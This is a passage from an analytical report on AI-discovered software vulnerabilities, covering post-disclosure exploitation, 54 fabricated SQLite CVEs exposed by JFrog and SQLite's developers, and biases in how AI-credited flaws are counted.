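Google saw one group of attackers exploit the flaw within four days of its public disclosure and five more groups within seven days. They used it to get into selected organisations, then gave themselves higher privileges, stole data, and installed cryptocurrency miners and malware, including SNOWLIGHT and SPARKRAT.

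This settles most of the questions that are hard to answer for the other cases. The flaw was real, attackers could reach it over the internet without an account, and the attack worked against real installations. A flaw like that scores 9.8 on CVSS version 3.1 if it gives complete control. It is less impressive for its novelty, because command injection is one of the oldest kinds of software error. Fuzzers can easily miss it, as they can other errors that cause no crash.

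The attacks came after the disclosure. Attackers who already knew about the flaw would have had little reason to wait, so they probably learned of it from the announcement or the patch. This complicates the usual argument for finding flaws first. The AI discovery let BeyondTrust fix the flaw, but everyone using the software then had to install the fix before attackers reached them.

Google thinks the same process explains most of the growth in attacks, which it attributes to attackers quickly turning known high-risk flaws into weapons "rather than a flood of new zero-days" (quoted by Greig, 2026, in *Google*). It says attackers may be using language models to compare software versions and study patches. One case is weak evidence about AI-found flaws in general, and Google calls the attacks on such flaws an early indicator, not an established trend.

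### Fifty-four invented CVEs

A CVE can also describe a flaw that does not exist. In late July 2026 a new GitHub account published advisories for several dozen supposed flaws, many of them in SQLite, and MITRE issued CVEs for them. Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, reports that the software-security company JFrog audited 55 of the advisories and found that 54 were fabricated and one described a real bug with unverified details.

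Berger examined six of the SQLite entries closely. He built the official releases with AddressSanitizer and ran the queries that supposedly triggered the flaws. None caused a memory error. The advisories also contradicted SQLite's source code:

| CVE | Score | What the source code shows |
|---|---|---|
| 2026-51302 | 9.8 | The affected version doesn't contain the function the advisory mentions |
| 2026-51303 | 9.8 | The file that supposedly received the fix didn't change |
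| 2026-51300 | 9.1 | The cited lines are a comment and an unrelated request for memory |
| 2026-51297 | 8.8 | The affected version doesn't contain the function the advisory mentions |
| 2026-51296 | 7.5 | The cited lines are 3555 and 3575, but the file has 2,706 lines |
| 2026-51304 | 7.5 | SQLite clears the pointer right after freeing the memory, so nothing can use it later |

CVE-2026-51302 describes a flaw that doesn't exist. Red Hat first gave it a score of 10.0, the highest possible, and by the next day had lowered this to 7.6, which is still high.

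No step in the process would have caught the fabrication. Anyone can submit a description and a proposed score through MITRE's public form, and Berger points out that neither MITRE nor the databases downstream require a working demonstration. Coopersmith (2026), in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, says that most organisations that assign CVE numbers to flaws in other people's software rely on the honour system, since they often lack the money or equipment to reproduce a report. SQLite's lead developer, Hipp, could have exposed the entries quickly, but MITRE didn't ask him. He wrote in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (2026) that he heard about them from outside security analysts on 29 July.

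MITRE rejected the entries two days later, apparently all at once. If so, the one real bug lost its identifier along with the 54 invented ones. Hipp attributed the quick removal to complaints from other organisations. He did not want SQLite to become a numbering authority, because of the paperwork.

The advisories are false, but it is less certain that a language model wrote them. JFrog relied on GPTZero, a program that estimates whether text is machine-written, and such programs make mistakes. But the imaginary functions and line numbers closely resemble those in the invented reports that curl received. A curl maintainer read each of those reports before anything became official, whereas these advisories got official numbers and critical severity scores before any such review.

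Even a genuine SQLite flaw would seldom deserve a severity score of 9.8. SQLite's developers say on their CVE page that every past vulnerability required an attacker who could run their own SQL or get an application to open a malicious database file, and that few real applications allow either. They also complain that people who look for flaws are rewarded for the number and severity of the CVEs they write.

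Invented entries distort the comparison between AI finds and other flaws. Those not credited to an AI are counted as other flaws, where they add high severity scores but can never be exploited. The 54 entries JFrog audited hardly matter among some 60,000, but nobody has audited the rest in the same way. Epoch AI deals with this by counting only CVEs from 21 well-known organisations, which makes its data cleaner but leaves out most small projects.

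Fake material also affects the evidence on exploits. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for CVEs from 2025 and linked much of that year's growth to AI-generated proof-of-concept code, some of which doesn't work.

### What AI credits leave out

These datasets count a flaw as an AI find only if somebody mentions the AI. For example, a count based on credits would miss most of the Firefox bugs that Mythos Preview found, because Mozilla credited them to its own staff. Such bugs are counted among the "other" flaws. If they resemble the AI-credited ones, they make AI-found flaws and the rest look more alike than they are.

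According to ITPro, Google's researchers say that large cloud providers routinely fix AI-found flaws in their running services without requesting a CVE, which they usually reserve for software that customers install themselves. These flaws therefore appear in neither group. Some were probably serious, since cloud services are exposed to the internet, but the provider's fix protects every customer at once.

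Publicity biases the results in the opposite direction. Companies such as Hacktron and AISLE sell their discovery systems, and a critical flaw in a famous product is better advertising than a crash in an obscure one. Anthropic's reviewed sample also favours findings that look serious. Many minor finds never become CVEs, including most of those Anthropic sent to curl in November, so they don't appear in Google's or VulnCheck's data. The 50% share for remote code execution is therefore probably higher than the share among all the flaws AI tools find.

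The risk from a flaw also depends on who finds it. The Next Web notes that much of the record number of CVEs comes from vendors finding flaws in their own products, and that Google had reported most of the flaws it fixed in a recent Chrome update. A vendor can have a fix ready before anyone outside the company knows of the flaw. If outside researchers find a larger share of AI-credited flaws than of other flaws, the two groups would pose different risks even if the flaws were identical.

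Flaws that attackers find with AI are the hardest to count, because attackers don't seek credit for them. In Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026), John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat-intelligence group, estimated that for every zero-day his team can trace to AI there are "probably many more". In Google's data, the number of zero-days that attackers used rose only modestly, from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026, though August alone had 22.

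Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that this could mean either that AI isn't yet good enough to find important zero-days on a large scale, or that attackers are finding them and keeping quiet. He thought the second less likely because so many researchers are looking with the same tools. The first is hard to reconcile with what Mythos Preview found in Firefox and FreeBSD. A third possibility is that attackers don't need to look for new flaws, because thousands have recently been disclosed, some found by AI, and attackers can exploit them before people install the patches.
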